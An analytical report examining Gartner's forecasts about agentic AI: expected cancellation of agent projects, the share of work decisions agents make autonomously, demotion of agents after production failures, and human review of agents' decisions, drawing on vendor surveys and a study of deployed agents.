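*What the 2026 Hype Cycle for Agentic AI Reveals* placed agentic AI at the "Peak of Inflated Expectations", the highest point on the Hype Cycle, Gartner's chart of how expectations of a technology rise, fall and settle as it matures. In the 2026 edition of Gartner's survey of chief information officers and other technology executives, only 17% of organizations had deployed AI agents, while more than 60% expected to do so within two years. The 2027 edition ran from May to July 2026, so the 17% figure probably dates from mid-2025, about when Gartner made its cancellation forecast.

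The 17% figure is relevant mainly to the 15% forecast, since an organization without agents can't leave decisions to them. It is little evidence of how many projects are canceled, because a company that scrapped nine agents and then deployed one would still be counted in the 17%.

*Fewer than 25% of enterprises have scaled AI successfully* (Gross, 2026) describes a Gartner survey covering AI of every kind. Gartner questioned more than 1,300 leaders of organizations with over $50 million in revenue between January and April 2026, and reported that 22% of organizations had scaled AI across multiple business units or "adopted an AI-first approach". The other 78% could include companies that are happy using AI in one department. Much of the AI may not be agentic, since an assistant that drafts emails would also count.

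In October 2026, Gartner put the chance that an AI use case succeeds at one in five. *'Volume is not value' when it comes to AI* (Gibson, 2026) reports this figure alongside the 2027 survey of 2,002 respondents. It is unclear whether the figure comes from that survey, and how Gartner defined success. According to *Gartner says CIOs must apply the brakes on AI* (Martins, 2026), the rate had not changed in a year, yet 58% of executives reported a positive return on AI. Both can be true if one successful project earns more than several failures cost.

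Companies don't necessarily cancel projects that fall short. If agentic projects succeed as often as AI use cases in general, one time in five, and companies never cancel a successful one, then 80 of every 100 projects fall short. Companies would have to cancel more than half of those 80 to pass Gartner's 40%.

Gibson reports that only 31% of CIOs had guidelines for deciding when a pilot should not go into production, and only 17% for abandoning low-value AI already in production. Without such guidelines, a disappointing project can continue for years. Gartner encourages companies to adopt them. If they do, they could cancel more projects, which would make Gartner's cancellation forecast more likely to come true.

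### The survey of abandoned projects

The figure closest to a cancellation rate comes from SnapLogic, which sells software for connecting applications, data and agents. Its *New Research Reveals 54% of Enterprises Have Abandoned Agentic AI Projects* (November 2026) attributed these decisions to unclear business value. 3GEM surveyed 1,000 IT decision-makers in the UK, the US and Germany between July 21 and August 4, according to Bacudo's *Most firms ditch agentic AI projects over unclear value* (2026). TechRadar also covered the survey, in Hale's *'Enterprises need to connect AI to the right data'* (2026), but its headline referred to "AI projects" in general and to unclear "goals".

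The 54% is a share of enterprises, so it is compatible with very different cancellation rates for projects. If each enterprise in the survey had started five agentic projects and those in the 54% had each abandoned one, companies would have canceled about 11% of all the projects. If those in the 54% had abandoned all five, the rate would be 54%.

There are reasons to expect the final rate to be higher than the rate in August 2026. The deadline was still almost 17 months away, and the 54% covers only one of Gartner's three causes, so adding projects dropped over cost or risk could only raise it. About half of agentic projects were also still proofs of concept or pilots in November and December 2025, according to a survey by the software company Dynatrace (2026) of 919 senior leaders responsible for agentic AI at companies with revenues of at least $100 million. Verma expected hype to hide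 the cost of moving beyond this stage. But half of SnapLogic's respondents felt pressure to keep investing in agents even when the business case was hard to prove, which would keep some weak projects going.

Two other vendors have published figures that appear to conflict. In Snowflake's *From Pilot to Profit*, executives expect about 41% of the agentic initiatives they sponsor to fail over the next three years. That figure is close to Gartner's, but it measures expected failure, and some of the executives may have had Gartner's forecast in mind when they answered. In Jitterbit's *The State of Agentic AI & Automation*, which covers more than 1,500 businesses, only 2.5% reported project failure or a negative return.

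Jitterbit's low figure doesn't rule out many cancellations. Its respondents judged their AI automation projects overall, and companies had an average of 28 agents, according to Jitterbit's *‘AI Accountability’ tops list of enterprise requirements for new AI tools* (2026). A company could drop several agents and still report good value. That announcement gives 78% as the share of AI projects that deliver value, although Jitterbit's other account gives "more than three-quarters" as a share of respondents. Jitterbit sells automation software, so it benefits from good news about automation, while SnapLogic can present its own products as the remedy for bad news.

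### Gartner's forecast about demoted agents

In May 2026, Gartner separately forecast that 40% of enterprises would demote or decommission autonomous agents by 2027 because of governance gaps that companies notice only after something goes wrong in production. The forecast could come true even if very few agents are affected. If 100 enterprises run ten agents each and 40 of those enterprises demote one agent, the 40% forecast is met with only 4% of agents demoted.

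None of those 40 agents would count as a canceled project either. If the invoice agent paid the wrong supplier, the company might require a clerk to approve each payment. The project would continue, but the agent would no longer decide on payments alone. Demotions therefore matter more for the 15% forecast than for the cancellation forecast.

Companies show some signs of becoming more cautious. In August 2026, the technology news site VentureBeat surveyed 140 of its readers and panel members about letting agents change live computer systems without human review. Among those whose organizations deploy autonomous agents, 56% already allowed some such changes or were preparing to within a year, down from 75% in July (Plumb, 2026, *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*). The share who expected to keep human approval rose from 20% to 42%.

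A 19-point fall in one month is suspiciously large. Different people answered in July and August, and all of them had chosen to take part. The August group included more people with the final say on buying AI, but the share fell even further among people with that authority, from 88% to 61%.

The same survey suggests why companies might be wary. Among respondents whose organizations test AI before release, 61% said that within the previous year at least one agent or AI feature had passed the tests and then caused a failure that affected customers. Gartner expects this sort of incident to lead to demotions.

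Gartner repeated its original forecast after publishing the one about demotions. On August 26, 2026, Hayashi, an analyst at Gartner Japan, told a conference that companies would cancel over 40% of agentic projects by the end of 2027, according to DIGITAL X's *エージェント型AIプロジェクトは2027年末までに4割が中止、ガートナーが説く回避策* (2026). The number, deadline and three causes were the same as 14 months earlier. Gartner evidently still stood by the forecast, but repeating it is not evidence of how many projects companies had canceled by then.

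### How often people check what agents decide

*Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed account of how much agents do alone. It draws on interviews with 20 teams that had built agents and 306 survey responses from practitioners, all collected between April and November 2025. The analysis focuses on the 86 responses about systems in production or in pilots.

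Most of these agents ran only briefly before a person stepped in. Among the 60 systems for which respondents reported the number of steps, 68% ran for at most 10, and 47% ran for fewer than five. Only 31 respondents answered a question about checking the agent's output, and 74% of them said that people checked whether it was correct.

The step counts show that people are closely involved, but they can't be converted into a share of decisions. An agent could make one decision in three steps by looking up a customer's order, seeing that the courier had lost it and sending a replacement. Another agent could spend nine steps gathering documents and then leave the decision to a person.

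Another problem for the 15% forecast is that a strict count might exclude decisions made by most of the systems described in the interviews. Gartner's definition of agentic AI requires a system to plan autonomously, but in 16 of the 20 cases the builders had set the sequence of tasks in advance. One system for insurance approvals always looked up the patient's coverage, then reviewed whether the treatment was medically necessary, then identified risks. The AI model completed each task by itself but could not change the sequence.

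Pan and colleagues recruited people through their own networks and at events for agent developers, and left out projects that never reached a pilot, so their sample probably leans toward capable teams. Even those teams deliberately limited what their agents could do. But the study predates the much stronger models of 2026, and companies may have loosened some of the limits since.

Dynatrace's *The pulse of agentic AI* (2026), a survey of 919 leaders, reports that people verify 69% of the decisions that agents make. But Dynatrace also describes the result as a share of respondents, writing that humans validate agents' decisions "for more than two-thirds of respondents". If 69% of companies check *some* decisions, the share of decisions that they check could be much lower. In either case, the leaders were describing their own companies, which is less reliable than counting decisions in the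 agents' logs. Dynatrace also sells software for monitoring such systems, so it benefits if companies think that agents need close supervision.

### How many decisions agents would have to take

If the 69% is a share of agents' decisions, the other 31% are unchecked. Agents would then have to make about 48% of all work decisions for the unchecked ones to reach 15% of the total (0.15 / 0.31 = 0.484).

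This calculation assumes that a decision isn't autonomous if a person verifies it. It also assumes that the 69% applies beyond the large companies in the survey and will still hold in 2028, and that decisions by people and agents can be counted the same way.

The first assumption may be too strict. A clerk might verify a payment the day after the agent made it, and the agent would still have decided alone. If half of the verified decisions were like this, 65.5% of agents' decisions would be autonomous, and agents would need to make only about 23% of all work decisions.

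Organizations without agents make the target harder to reach. The table assumes that every organization makes the same number of decisions, and uses Gartner's figures of 17% for organizations that had deployed agents and 60% for those that expected to:

| Organizations with agents | Agents' decisions that are autonomous | Share of decisions agents must take in those organizations |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 31% | 48% |
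| 60% | 31% | 81% |
| 60% | 65.5% | 38% |
| 60% | 100% | 25% |
| 17% | 100% | 88% |
| 17% | 31% | 285%, which is impossible |

At the level of adoption Gartner measured, agents could make 15% of work decisions only if they made nearly every decision in the organizations that had them, with almost no supervision. If adoption reaches 60%, the forecast becomes possible, but agents would still need to make a quarter of the decisions in those organizations without a person's approval.

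The target is easier to reach than it sounds if small decisions count fully, as they did for the ticket-sorting agent. Agents could also reach it sooner if large organizations, which make more decisions, adopt them first.

### Agents inside business applications

In August 2025, Gartner (2025) also forecast that 40% of enterprise applications would include agents built for specific tasks by the end of 2026, up from less than 5% in 2025. Later in the same announcement, it wrote "up to 40%", which is a much weaker claim. If the share is 12% at the end of December, for example, only the weaker version will be right.

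In October 2024, Gartner had expected agentic AI in 33% of enterprise applications by 2028. This forecast, made less than a year later, gave a higher share about two years sooner. Vendors may have been adding agents faster than Gartner had foreseen, but the two forecasts may also define agents differently. The later one covers "task-specific" agents, which it describes as assistants with "task specialization capabilities" added.

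The surveys above can't test this forecast, because they measured companies' use of agents, while the forecast is about what vendors build into their products. Even if 17% of organizations use agents, 40% of applications could contain them. Agent washing would inflate any count based on vendors' own product descriptions.

### What better models change

Verma forecast cancellations partly because she thought the models of mid-2025 could not achieve complex business goals on their own. Models have improved a great deal since then, and by late 2026 the strongest often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

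But software is unusually easy to check, because developers can run it to test whether it works. Most of the agents described in the interviews by Pan and colleagues could not be checked this quickly. The team behind the insurance system learned of its mistakes only from later consequences, such as financial losses or delayed approvals for patients.

Verma's description of the models is out of date, but companies still have good reason to review agents' work on complex tasks. In its 2026 Hype Cycle, Gartner still judged that fully autonomous agents were not ready for most business uses. An agent that succeeds at software may also not be able to do a company's other work, so the company needs to try it on that work, and some of those trials will end in cancellation.

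Better models help more with risk than with Gartner's other two causes of cancellation, because they make fewer errors, such as confusing two suppliers when handling invoices. But the forecast refers specifically to inadequate risk controls, and a company must still decide how much money an agent can spend without approval. Replacing the model can also create new problems. Pan and colleagues found that a newer model could break an agent whose instructions and tests suited the old one, and that some teams kept the old model running alongside the new one.

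Costs could rise or fall. A better model needs less correction and can help write the code that connects an agent to older systems, but a company that gives agents longer tasks also uses the model more. Hayashi warned at Gartner Japan's conference that vendors were moving from fixed fees to usage-based charges, according to DIGITAL X. In SnapLogic's survey, 89% of enterprises had overspent on agents to some degree, and only 42% of respondents said they could accurately forecast their AI spending, Bacudo reports. Daryl Plummer said in Gartner's November keynote that companies were spending 18 times as much to get a successful AI project as they had two years earlier, according to Martins.

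Better models will probably help less with unclear value than with the other causes of cancellation. A more capable agent may save more time, but the company still has to measure the saving, and a script may do the routine work more cheaply. In SnapLogic's survey, 48% of respondents said they struggled, or expected to struggle, to measure the return on agentic AI.

Better models could even cause some cancellations. A company that built its invoice agent around a weak model in 2025 might scrap it in 2027 and buy a product that needs far less supervision. Gartner would count that as a canceled project, even though agents at the company would be making more decisions than before.
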